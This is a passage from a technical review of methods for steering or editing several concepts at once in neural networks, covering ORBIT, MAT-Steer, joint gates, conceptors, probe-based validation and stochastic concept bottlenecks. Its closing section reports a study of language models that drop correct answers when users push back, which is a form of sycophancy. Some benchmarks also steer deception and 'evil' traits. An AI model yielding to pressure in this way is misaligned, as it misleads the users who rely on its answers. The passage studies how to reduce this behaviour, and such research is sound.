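Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours: opposing immigration, agreeableness, myopia, wealth seeking and sycophancy about politics. Each behaviour's steering vector was the difference between the average hidden state for answers that matched the behaviour and the average for answers that didn't. Used alone, every vector except the one for sycophancy changed the model's answers to two-choice questions.

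They then merged the five vectors into one in eight ways, by summing or averaging them, with or without first scaling each by the strength that had worked best individually, and then adding or subtracting the result. Only myopia still showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. For immigration, the effect generally had the wrong sign, so adding the merged vector made the model less opposed to it. With some versions of the merged vector, the model gave the same answer almost every time.

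The cross-effect formula predicts a wrong sign when the other vectors in a sum overlap negatively with the one of interest and outweigh it. Van der Weij and colleagues did not measure the overlaps, so this explanation is a guess.

Adding each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth seeking changed about as much as they did when steered alone, while the changes in agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less reliable. Accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points at moderate steering strengths.

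This is still a form of addition. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the state it receives, so by layer 15 all five vectors are in the same hidden state. The search also covered 81 values of a shared strength instead of a few fixed combinations, which may account for some of the improvement.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that plain addition works when two vectors are nearly orthogonal, as with those for output language and refusal suppression. It becomes less reliable as their cosine similarity rises, as with language and conciseness in later layers.

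### ORBIT's single rotation

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a set of steering vectors is from this ideal. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines between vectors for five conversational tones ranged from −0.45 (concise and expert) to 0.46 (casual and empathetic). The vectors for personality traits differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8 at layer 7, and which trait had the longest vector varied by layer. The longest vector dominates a plain sum, and rescaling all the vectors to the same length doesn't remove the overlaps.

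ORBIT replaces the sum with one rotation of the hidden state h. It needs pairs of examples with and without each behaviour, but no gradient-based training. The procedure has six steps:

1. Build a plane for each behaviour. Its first axis, a_k, is the difference of class averages, scaled to length 1. The second is the main direction in which the differences between individual pairs vary, made perpendicular to the first.
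2. Build a joint subspace. A singular value decomposition of all the axes gives an orthonormal basis E for the space they span, which has at most 2K dimensions for K behaviours.
3. Compute a gate for each behaviour. A gate is a number, calculated from the state, that controls an edit. Here it is g_k = max(0, −a_k·h), which is zero unless the token's state points away from the behaviour.
4. Choose a direction t by adding up the g_k a_k and scaling the result to length 1. If every gate is zero, leave the state alone.
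5. Rotate. Split h into the part inside the joint subspace, EEᵀh, and the rest. Replace the inside part with t multiplied by that part's length, and keep the rest unchanged.
6. Optionally, add a push along each behaviour's direction, in proportion to its gate.

The rotation doesn't change the length of the state, but the push can. ORBIT repeats steps 3 to 6 at two points in every layer, on the normalised copy of the state that the attention and feed-forward parts take as input.

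The push adds ordinary steering vectors, weighted by the gates. Ghasemi and colleagues define it as the difference between class averages, projected onto the behaviour's plane. The projection doesn't change that difference, because it already lies along the plane's first axis.

### What the rotation leaves unprotected

Suppose an editor wants answers that are expert and concise. The axes are (1, 0, 0) for expert and (−0.45, 0.89, 0) for concise, and their cosine is −0.45. The joint subspace consists of the first two entries. The state (−1, 1, 2) has inner products of −1 with expert and 1.34 with concise, so only the expert gate opens.

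The part inside the subspace, (−1, 1), has length 1.41. ORBIT rotates it onto the expert axis, giving (1.41, 0, 2). The expert reading is now 1.41, but the concise reading has fallen to −0.64. The state was already concise, as the editor wanted, but a closed gate only stops ORBIT from steering toward a behaviour and doesn't protect that behaviour.

The third entry stays at 2 because it lies outside the joint subspace. A probe's reading is guaranteed to stay fixed only if its direction is perpendicular to the whole subspace. The vectors for deception and dishonesty, for example, have an average cosine of 0.76, so steering one usually moves the other.

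The editor also can't choose the new readings. The 1.41 came from the length of the original state, so another token would end up with a different value. With the earlier quadratic program, the editor could instead require both readings to be at least 0.5. The program would move the state to (0.5, 1, 2), where the readings are 0.5 and 0.67. This edit has a length of 1.5, compared with 2.6 for the rotation.

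Ghasemi and colleagues say that tokens further from the target get a stronger correction. This holds for the push but not the rotation, because step 4 scales t to length 1 however large or small the gates are. With a single behaviour, a state of (−0.01, 1) in that behaviour's plane turns by about 90 degrees, while a state of (0.01, 1) does not move.

### How well ORBIT steers

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two benchmarks. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that suit any of five tones: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. TraitFactory, which is new, has 1,077 questions meant to bring out personality traits. The main tests used five of its traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. GPT-4o-Mini rated how strongly each answer showed each target behaviour, from 0 to 10.

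An average rating can improve even when one behaviour gets worse, so the researchers also report a geometric gain. This is the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes, made negative unless every target behaviour improved. Gains of 4 and 1 give 2, while a gain of 4 and a loss of 1 give −2.

The table averages the published results over the three models:

| Target behaviours | Rating, unsteered | Rating, adding vectors | Rating, ORBIT | Geometric gain, adding vectors | Geometric gain, ORBIT |
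|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tone | 3.92 | 6.14 | 6.43 | 2.79 | 3.00 |
| 2 tones | 5.04 | 5.80 | 6.16 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| 3 tones | 5.20 | 5.62 | 5.68 | −0.07 | 0.28 |
| 1 trait | 1.37 | 2.59 | 3.46 | 2.32 | 3.34 |
| 2 traits | 1.70 | 2.15 | 3.61 | 0.57 | 1.76 |
| 3 traits | 1.86 | 2.13 | 3.59 | 0.39 | 0.94 |

ORBIT has a large advantage for traits but a small one for tones, and almost none when steering three tones at once. K-Steering, which follows the gradient of a trained classifier, stayed within 0.4 points of the unsteered model on average. ORBIT's answers were nearly as coherent as unsteered ones in most tests, and its accuracy on six general benchmarks mostly changed by less than three percentage points.

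The ratings can be compared within a row but not between rows. Every tone appears equally often in the sets of one, two and three tones, yet the unsteered rating rises from 3.92 to 5.20, so the judge seems to give higher scores when it rates several tones together.

The geometric gain should also be interpreted with care. With one behaviour it should equal the rise in the rating, but for single traits ORBIT raised the rating by 2.09 and its reported gain was 3.34. The researchers take the positive average gains to confirm that all the target behaviours improved together. But with three tones on Llama-3.2-3B, where the gain was 0.02, the weakest tone fell by 0.99 points on average, the same as with plain addition. The paper also gives two different figures, 57% and 81%, for how often target traits improved in one of the two-trait tests.

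ORBIT can raise one behaviour while lowering another. On Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the casual rating from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered the expert rating from 7.31 to 1.41, although coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100. These two behaviours are probably easy to move in opposite directions, since casual answers rarely sound expert.

The push seems to raise the score more than the rotation does. For pairs of traits on Qwen, plain addition at a strength of zero, which makes no edit, scored 2.13. The rotation alone scored 2.43, and the rotation with a full push scored 3.51. Doubling the push raised the score to 4.12 but lowered coherence from 82 to 57.

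Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with rotating toward empathy and sycophancy one at a time. Without steering, the ratings were 6.75 for empathy and 1.94 for sycophancy. Rotating toward empathy first gave 6.75 and 1.88, and rotating toward sycophancy first gave 7.31 and 2.00, so the result depends on the order. ORBIT reached 8.75 and 3.44. But the sequential versions used only rotations, so if ORBIT included its usual push, part of its lead came from the push and not from the joint subspace.

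### MAT-Steer's learned vectors

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learn both the steering vectors and their gates. Their method, MAT-Steer, changes the output of the attention step at one layer, a, to

a + G_1(a) u_1 + G_2(a) u_2 + …

where each gate is G_k(a) = sigmoid(v_k·a + c_k), with learned weights v_k and a learned offset c_k. A gate is always between 0 and 1, so it can apply a vector in full, weaken it or almost switch it off. Afterwards, the method restores the original length of a.

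Training minimises a sum of four terms:

- The main term compares edited examples of undesirable text with examples of desirable text. It compares the whole distributions instead of only their averages, so the two sets of texts need not answer the same prompts.
- A second term penalises open gates on desirable examples, which need no correction.
- A sparsity term penalises open gates on undesirable examples, so that only the most relevant vectors act on each token.
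- The last term penalises the squared cosine between every pair of steering vectors.

With Llama-3.1-8B, one set of vectors improved the model on three multiple-choice tests together:

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.91% | 48.10% | 51.77% |
| Fine-tuning on preferences (DPO) | 56.10% | 55.94% | 57.51% |
| Best rival steering method (LITO) | 58.63% | 54.08% | 58.14% |
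| MAT-Steer | 61.94% | 57.59% | 60.32% |

With a tenth of the training examples, MAT-Steer scored 60.05% on truthfulness, more than fine-tuning scored with all of them. When GPT-4 scored open-ended answers for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, MAT-Steer beat LITO in 55.82% of comparisons.

Making the vectors orthogonal seems to have helped least. The main term alone scored 53.82% on truthfulness. Adding the orthogonality penalty raised this to 54.37%, compared with 55.48% for the penalty on desirable examples and 56.73% for the sparsity penalty. These results are stronger evidence for leaving most tokens unedited than for removing overlap between the vectors. But a test of truthfulness alone may not show how much the vectors interfere with toxicity and bias.

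The orthogonality penalty doesn't involve the probes, so it doesn't hold other readings fixed either. The gates can't fully correct for overlap, because this sometimes requires subtracting another concept's direction, as in the two-probe example, and a sigmoid gate is never negative.

MAT-Steer did much worse when Ghasemi and colleagues ran it. On pairs of traits with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.51, compared with 1.42 for no steering and 3.08 for ORBIT. With another Llama model, it made open-ended answers less helpful, less coherent and longer, although the aim was the opposite in each case. Ghasemi and colleagues, who have a rival method, chose the settings for these tests, as Nguyen and colleagues did for theirs.

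### Training gates together

The newest test covers far more combinations. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, paired nine output languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as formal or informal and funny or serious, on nine models. They keep every steering vector fixed as a difference of averages and train only its strength, which is a linear function of the hidden state:

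α_k = v_k·h + c_k

The gates act at every layer, and training adjusts them until the model predicts example texts that show the requested behaviours. A further penalty keeps the strengths close to a constant that works well for the model, because the gates tend to switch off without this penalty.

The researchers trained gates for pairs of behaviours in three ways, which resemble the summed, sequential and joint corrections. They trained each gate alone and then used the two together, trained the second gate with the first already active, or trained both at once. The score combines how well the answer follows the language and the behaviour with whether it still answers the question:

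| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first active | 78.3 |
| Asking for both in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Adding vectors at constant strength | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

The first, second and fourth rows use the same vectors, so the differences between them come from the strengths. Training a gate alone leaves out states that another vector has already changed, and joint training includes them. Joint training also gives the gates examples of the combination itself, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

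ORBIT's low score is a useful check on its own paper's results, though that paper tested it on tones and traits, while most of these tests include a switch of language. Prompting is a stronger baseline than most steering papers include, and only the gates trained with another vector active beat it.

Joint gates also damaged general knowledge less than constant addition did. On two Llama models, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 63.9% with a pair of joint gates, 41.6% with constant addition and 70.7% without steering. However, each combination needs its own training.

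Exact joint correction multiplies the probe directions by the entries of G⁻¹r. Like these gates, each of those entries is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of h, so trained gates could learn the joint correction exactly if the steering vectors were the probe directions. The doctor's solver calculates the constants and weights from her probes and targets, while Gurgurov and colleagues find them by training on text, which gives no guarantee about any probe's reading.

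### Conceptors

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, use a matrix for each behaviour instead of a vector. They collect hidden states from examples of the behaviour, compute R, the average of hhᵀ over those states, and form the conceptor

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

The edited state is βCh, where β sets the overall scale. The conceptor C multiplies the state's component along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue λ by λ/(λ + α⁻²). This leaves components nearly unchanged in directions where the examples are large and shrinks the others toward zero. The conceptor is therefore a soft projection, with the same kind of factor as the penalised joint correction.

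Conceptors combine through Boolean operations. NOT is I − C, OR pools the two sets of examples, and AND is

(C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

Suppose two conceptors share a direction. If both multiply it by 0.9, their AND multiplies it by 0.82, but if one multiplies it by 0.9 and the other by 0.1, their AND multiplies it by just under 0.1. AND therefore keeps a direction only if both behaviours use it, and it gives the same result in either order.

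On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the AND of two conceptors beat the average of two steering vectors on all three combined tasks. On one of them, translating a word into French and giving its opposite, it also beat a steering vector made from examples of the combined task. These tasks have one-word answers, and the researchers leave harder behaviours and the effect on the model's other abilities to future work. The effect on other abilities matters because a conceptor changes every direction it doesn't fully preserve, including those that carry unrelated concepts.

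### Comparison with exact joint correction

| Method | Targets hit | Readings held | Training | Adding a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact joint correction | Every target, if the probe directions are independent | Every reading on the list | One linear probe per concept | Train one probe and update the Gram matrix |
| ORBIT | No target values | Only readings perpendicular to the joint subspace | None, but the push needs tuning | Build one plane, recompute the basis and retune the push |
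| MAT-Steer | No target values | None, though the gates tend to stay closed on desirable text | Vectors and gates, on labelled examples | Retrain all the vectors and gates |
| Joint gates | No target values | None | Gates, on texts that show the whole combination | Retrain the gates for each new combination |
| Conceptors | No target values | None | None, but the scale and α need tuning | Compute one matrix and combine it with the others |

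All five take little compute to run compared with the model itself. A conceptor is the largest, with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that takes 67 megabytes, but it can be merged into the network's existing weights. Computing a conceptor takes on the order of d³ operations, once per concept.

None of these experiments compares its method with exact joint correction, so they don't show which approach produces better text. The closest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues and Ogasawara and colleagues, who tested joint methods on language models with mixed results.

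The doctor needs the joint correction because only that method guarantees that she can specify all 13 readings. Someone who wants a warmer-sounding, more concise chatbot has no natural target value for either trait, and jointly trained gates have the strongest results so far for such requests. If the list of behaviours changes often, retraining becomes burdensome, and ORBIT or a joint correction with existing probes is easier to maintain.

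## Testing a multi-concept edit when the concepts are correlated

After a joint correction, the doctor's 13 probes give exactly the readings she asked for. These readings are not evidence that the edit changed the right concepts, because the solver computed the edit to produce them. They would match her targets just as exactly if one of the probes had been trained on randomly shuffled labels. To judge the edit, she needs validation probes, a second set that was not used to compute it.

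The second set matters most when the edit is long. Suppose the editing probes are again (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the validation probe for the first concept points 10 degrees away from (1, 0). Correcting the first concept alone moves the state by (1, 0), which raises the validation reading by 0.98. The joint correction for targets of 1 and −1 moves the state by (1, −3) and raises the reading by either 0.46 or 1.51, depending on which side of (1, 0) the validation probe lies. Ten degrees is a small disagreement, since the directions typically differed by more than 25 degrees when Gao and colleagues refitted probes on different subsets of the same examples. In thousands of dimensions, however, much of that difference may be perpendicular to the edit.

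### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned this idea into a standard test. Their validation probes give a probability for each value of a concept, and they score an edit on two measures:

completeness = 1 − distance from the intended probabilities

selectivity = 1 − (distance from the original probabilities) / (largest possible distance)

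Completeness applies to the concept being edited, and selectivity applies to every other concept, with the scores averaged if there are several. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the size of the change in the probability of "yes".

Suppose the validation probes agree with the editing probes about the toy state. The edema correction lowered the probability of edema from 95% to 12%. The intended probability is 0, so completeness is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The correction also lowered the probability of fracture from 82% to 67%, a change of 0.15 out of a possible 0.82, so selectivity is 1 − 0.15/0.82, or about 0.82.

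An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, so Canby and colleagues combine completeness (C) and selectivity (S) into a reliability score, their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). The edema correction has a reliability of 0.85. Leaving the state alone would give a completeness of 0.05 and a selectivity of 1, for a reliability of 0.09, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 0.52.

The intended probabilities depend on the request. If a doctor asks for a reading of −2, the intended probability of edema is 12%, and her edit has a completeness of 1 relative to that target. For methods that erase a concept, every value should be equally likely after the edit.

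### Making the concepts independent

A validation probe can also mislead if the concepts are correlated in its training data. If the probe uses edema to predict fracture, an edit that changes only edema will appear to change fracture too. Canby and colleagues therefore train validation probes on separate data, dropping examples until the two concepts are independent while keeping each concept as common as before.

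Suppose 400 of 1,000 X-rays show edema, and 200 of those also show a fracture. Of the 600 without edema, 120 show a fracture. Fractures appear in 32% of the whole collection, so for the two findings to be independent at their original rates, fractures should appear in 32% of each group. The largest subset that meets this condition and keeps edema at 40% has 625 X-rays: 250 with edema, of which 80 show a fracture, and 375 without edema, of which 120 do. This discards more than a third of the data, and a stronger correlation would mean discarding more.

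The researchers leave the correlations in the data for the editing probes, because someone editing a real network often can't remove them.

### Six methods on BERT

The experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018 that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". Each edit was meant to change or erase the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) in the hidden state at the blank, while preserving the number of the noun just before the blank. In the last layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the preceding noun's number with 88.4% accuracy.

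Canby and colleagues compared six methods:

- Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a linear classifier, removes the part of every state that lies along its weights, fits a new classifier to what is left, and repeats.
- RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal makes even the best linear classifier fail.
- AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers, but moves the state to the chosen side of every decision boundary instead of erasing the concept.
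- FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe, with a limit on how far each entry of the state may move. FGSM takes one step, PGD takes 40 small ones, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

The table gives the last-layer scores, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
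| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep is the closest of the six to the doctor's method, since it moves the state along linear probe directions toward a chosen value. It changed the subject's number completely but also disturbed the other noun. The gradient methods disturbed that noun much more, which fits the earlier worry that an optimiser can get the target output from a flexible probe in unintended ways.

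The gap between AlterRep and INLP is striking because both use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure itself is the problem. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so an erased state is unlike anything in the validation probe's training data. Validation probes are only trustworthy on states that roughly resemble real ones, so a very long joint correction could fail for the same reason.

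Edits with higher reliability generally had more effect on BERT's choice of verb. Without edits, BERT preferred the correct form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reversed nearly all of these choices at most strengths. The gradient methods could change BERT's choices as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity had fallen further. A large change in the output is therefore weak evidence that an edit changed only the intended concept.

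The ranking also depended on the layer. In layers 1 to 9, all three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep, and FGSM and PGD had the best scores overall in layer 4. AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. The researchers think that BERT may store grammatical number less linearly in its early and middle layers. If larger models are similar, the doctor's linear solver should work best near the end of the network, where fewer layers also remain to respond to the edit.

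BERT is old and small by current standards, and subject-verb agreement is an easy task. More importantly for joint editing, each edit targeted one concept and the test measured one other. None of the six methods tried to keep the second concept's reading fixed, so their selectivity scores don't show how well a joint correction would work.

### Extending the test to several concepts

The same definitions work for the doctor's two targets and 11 held readings, but an average alone can hide a low score on one concept. If one held concept has a selectivity of 0.2 and the other ten have a selectivity of 1, the average is still 0.93, so the worst score should appear next to it. For the targets, the useful figure is the fraction of edits that reach all of them at once.

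Requests that go with a correlation should also be scored separately from requests that go against it, because going against it takes a longer edit. A test made up mostly of requests that go with the correlation would not show this difficulty.

Making all 13 concepts independent of each other in the data isn't feasible, because 13 yes-or-no labels have 8,192 combinations and most collections of X-rays will lack many of them. A practical compromise is to balance the data for two concepts at a time and train a separate validation probe for each pair. If one combination of a pair's labels never occurs, that pair can't be balanced, and you can't tell from the data whether the network distinguishes the two concepts.

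A simulation allows a stronger test because it provides the true result of the requested change. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* uses a network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. The researchers edit its 192-entry hidden state once to change one object's horizontal and vertical velocity together. They then let the network predict 12 more steps and compare the predictions with a simulation in which the velocity really changes. They fitted the editing rule only on changes to one component of velocity, but it still worked for moderate changes to both. Edits to an object's position failed the checks for specificity.

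### Separate features with shared side effects

Since Canby and colleagues' study, two others have measured what happens to concepts that an edit was not meant to change. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses generated sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers controlled how strongly two of the labels, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. They then used linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder to look for the concepts in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

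Linear probes identified the concepts best, and their accuracy fell only once the correlation between two labels passed about 0.5. The autoencoders' features also looked well separated, since most responded to only one concept. The researchers therefore expected steering a feature to change only its own concept.

Steering the best feature for each concept also changed the other concepts, as measured by probes on the model's final layer. The selectivity score is the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in all the values of the others. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across autoencoders, models and levels of correlation. Each score covers seven to nine unintended values, so a score of 0.3 would mean that each of them moved, on average, about 40% as much as the target. These scores can't be compared with Canby and colleagues' selectivity, which has a maximum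 of 1.

When the correlation between concepts in the autoencoders' training sentences rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average selectivity went up in four of six cases. The side effects may be partly due to how strong the edits were, because the main test raised each feature to five times its highest activation in the training data.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. The features did not interact, but each still changed concepts unrelated to it, so a lack of interaction between two edits does not show that either is selective.

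We would expect this pattern from the cross-effect formula, since the side effects of linear edits add up. It is also encouraging for joint editing. If the effects also grow in proportion to the strength of the edit, an editor could measure how much each edit changes every concept at the final layer, put the results in a matrix and solve for the strengths that give the requested changes. In this method, which the paper doesn't test, the matrix would replace the Gram matrix and include everything that the later layers do to the edit.

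### When the probe moves more than the answer

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) compared the effect of an edit on a probe with its effect on the model's answer. Harada and Hamada gave 60 statements from a personality questionnaire to Llama-3-8B and asked which of five traits each statement described. For each trait, they found the neurons that responded to it most selectively. To switch an answer, they set the top 30% of neurons for the new trait to very high values and those for the true trait to very low ones.

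The success rate is the share of statements whose label changed to the intended trait, and the spillover rate is the share whose label changed to a third trait. At layer 16, the success rate measured by the probe exceeded 80% for some traits, with little spillover. Suppressing the true trait without boosting a new one mostly spread the labels across other traits, and spillover was about four times as common as success.

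The model's own answers were harder to change. Even with edits throughout the network, the success rate reached only about 50% for the best trait. For agreeableness and negative emotionality, spillover was about as common as success, and the model often answered "extraversion" instead. When the researchers edited only layer 16, the success rate was close to zero.

A doctor who checked only her probes could make the same mistake. The two measurements aren't perfectly comparable, because the probe test kept only the statements that the probe had originally labelled correctly. The study also used the same 60 statements to choose the neurons and train the probe, so the probe isn't independent by Canby and colleagues' standard. Because each statement has exactly one correct trait, the study can't show whether a model can change one trait while keeping the others.

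### Whether other readings should stay fixed

So far, any change in another concept has counted as an error. This suits a doctor who has looked at an X-ray, found two mistakes and agrees with the other 11 readings, because she wants only those two changed. Holding the other concepts fixed also makes the edit easier to interpret, since any change in the diagnosis must come from edema, fracture or something that has no probe. And some correlations are accidents of the data that an edit should not preserve, like the one between the timestamp and the white box in Erogullari and colleagues' photographs.

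A correction can also be evidence about concepts the doctor hasn't checked. If she rules out edema, fluid around the lungs becomes less likely too, because the two often have the same cause. Keeping the network's reading for fluid at its old value would ignore that evidence. Holding unchecked readings fixed could also produce a combination that never occurs, such as "edema" together with "no finding".

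*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) uses a photograph of a yellow warbler as an example. If the network misses that the bird is mainly yellow and a user corrects it, the probability of a yellow crown should also rise. An ordinary concept bottleneck model doesn't update that probability, so the user has to correct each related concept by hand.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the doctor says which readings she has checked. The readings she has corrected or confirmed should keep the values she gives them, while the unchecked ones can change in response to the new information. But to find out what the classifier would predict if this patient had no edema and everything else were the same, the other readings have to stay fixed, whether or not anyone has checked them.

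### Spreading a correction through a covariance

A stochastic concept bottleneck model predicts an average reading for each concept and a covariance matrix that describes how errors in the readings go together. The readings follow a normal distribution with average μ and covariance Σ. Let S be the set of concepts the user has specified and R the rest. When the user sets the readings in S to new values t, the expected readings of the rest become

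μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (t − μ_S)

Here Σ_RS holds the covariances between the two groups, and Σ_SS holds the covariances within the specified group. Suppose the edema reading has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the reading for fluid around the lungs. Lowering the edema reading by 5 then lowers the second reading by 5 × 2/4 = 2.5. If the second reading started at 1, it ends at −1.5, and the corresponding probability falls from 73% to 18%.

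If the doctor has confirmed the second reading, it belongs in S with a target equal to its current value. It then stays at 1, and the remaining concepts respond to both pieces of information. The inverse matrix makes sure that two correlated corrections don't count twice as evidence, much as G⁻¹ stops overlapping edits from being applied twice. (An edit that measures distance by the covariance of the hidden states moves unlisted readings by the same formula.)

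The choice of t needs more care than in an ordinary bottleneck model. A common rule sets a concept that the user marks as absent to the 5th percentile of its training predictions. Suppose that percentile is −3 for edema and the network already predicts −4. If the user confirms that edema is absent, the rule raises the prediction to −3, and the covariance then shifts related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search a 99% confidence region around the prediction for the values that best fit the user's corrections, and they only let each corrected concept move in the direction of its correction.

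The tests used 200 species of birds described by 112 concepts, small photographs with automatically generated concepts, and synthetic data. Before any corrections, the model identified 69.9% of the birds correctly, against 67.7% for the ordinary bottleneck model. As users supplied true concept values, its accuracy rose faster on all three datasets, especially over the first few corrections. It took no longer to run than the ordinary model, while an earlier way of modelling the dependencies, which predicts concepts one after another, was 15 times slower.

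Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that the covariance can be added to a finished bottleneck model without changing its existing weights. The table gives their results on the birds. The third and fourth columns are areas under the correction curves, which are roughly the average accuracy as more and more concepts are corrected:

| Model | Species accuracy, no corrections | Species accuracy over all corrections | Concept accuracy over all corrections | Training time |
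|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.955 | 0.983 | 120 minutes |
| Stochastic, trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 0.987 | 136 minutes |
| Covariance added later | 68.4% | 0.968 | 0.986 | 12 minutes |
| Covariance added later, trained on corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 0.987 | 235 minutes |

The best version reduced the average error in naming the species from 4.5% to 3.0%. For the first few corrections, though, the model trained from scratch did better than the 12-minute version. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that turning the covariance off restores the original predictions exactly, which could matter for a medical system that a regulator has already approved.

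Correcting a named concept may also affect information that the named concepts don't cover. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) add 20 unnamed variables to the bottleneck and include them in the covariance, so that correcting a named concept updates them too. Their hardest tests keep only 22 of 112 bird concepts and 9 of 85 animal concepts. They report that when the concept list is incomplete, their model predicts better than rival models and corrections still help. The method works only if the unnamed variables are related to the named ones without duplicating them.

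These benchmarks favour letting other readings move, partly because their corrections are always true, whereas a doctor can be wrong. The bird data also uses the same labels for a whole species, as Laguna and colleagues' animal photographs do, so knowing one concept's correct value helps a lot in predicting the rest. A patient with an unusual combination of findings is a harder case, because the covariance pulls the unchecked readings toward the usual pattern.

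A covariance also has no direction, so it doesn't show which concept causes the other. This is fine when the edit is treated as new evidence, since the doctor who learns that the lungs are clear also learns something about the heart. It would be a mistake to use the covariance for a hypothetical question about treatment, because draining fluid from the lungs does not cure the heart disease that caused it. Marcou and colleagues describe models that instead spread corrections along a causal graph, which suits hypothetical questions like this one.

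The doctor's own network has no bottleneck, but she could still combine the two approaches. She would use the covariance of her probes' readings to estimate new values for the concepts she hasn't checked, then use the joint correction to find the shortest edit that produces all the values. This combination has not been tested, and because the covariance is computed across the whole dataset, it may overstate how much she can infer from one correction about a particular X-ray.

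### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Some correlations are real but still shouldn't guide an edit. A developer may want a language model to stop abandoning correct answers when users object, which is a form of sycophancy, but still revise its answers when users present good evidence. Both behaviours involve revising an answer, so reducing one may well reduce the other. Ogasawara and colleagues had a similar problem when lowering sycophancy also lowered warmth.

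Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure the two behaviours separately. The yielding rate is how often a model drops a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one without giving a reason. The updating rate is how often it corrects a wrong answer after seeing a note that supports the right one. The table gives averages over four datasets of questions on facts, common misconceptions and arithmetic:

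| Model | Yielding | Updating, note given as a reference | Updating, note given as the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

They first tried to fix the problem by training. Training the models to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but at least one updating rate fell in 9 of those 12. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 32.9 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset and updated 53.7 points less often when given a reference note. Training for both behaviours together failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations.

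This may be because the two kinds of user message change the hidden state in similar directions. For each behaviour, the researchers computed the average change caused by the user's message, which applied pressure in one case and gave evidence in the other. The cosine between the two directions was typically about 0.6 and was positive for every model and dataset. Many of the same neurons and attention heads also contributed to both behaviours.

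They then steered the models on TruthfulQA, with and without removing the overlap between the two directions. To remove it, they subtracted from each direction its projection onto the other, as Shen and colleagues did for faces. They treated the steering strength as a setting to tune and set no target readings.

Ma and colleagues call a setting selective if yielding does not rise and both updating rates improve. Removing the overlap increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. But if every result were a coin flip, 4.5 to 9 settings would be selective on average, depending on how correlated the two updating rates were, so 10 is not much better than chance. The change also varied by model. Llama-3.2-3B went from zero selective settings to three, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from two to one.

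The best result for Gemma came from steering its attention heads without removing the overlap. Yielding fell by 10.3 points, and the two updating rates rose by 6.2 and 9.9 points. The researchers picked this setting after seeing the results of all the others, so the result shows what is possible on this test, but a developer should not expect the same on a new one.
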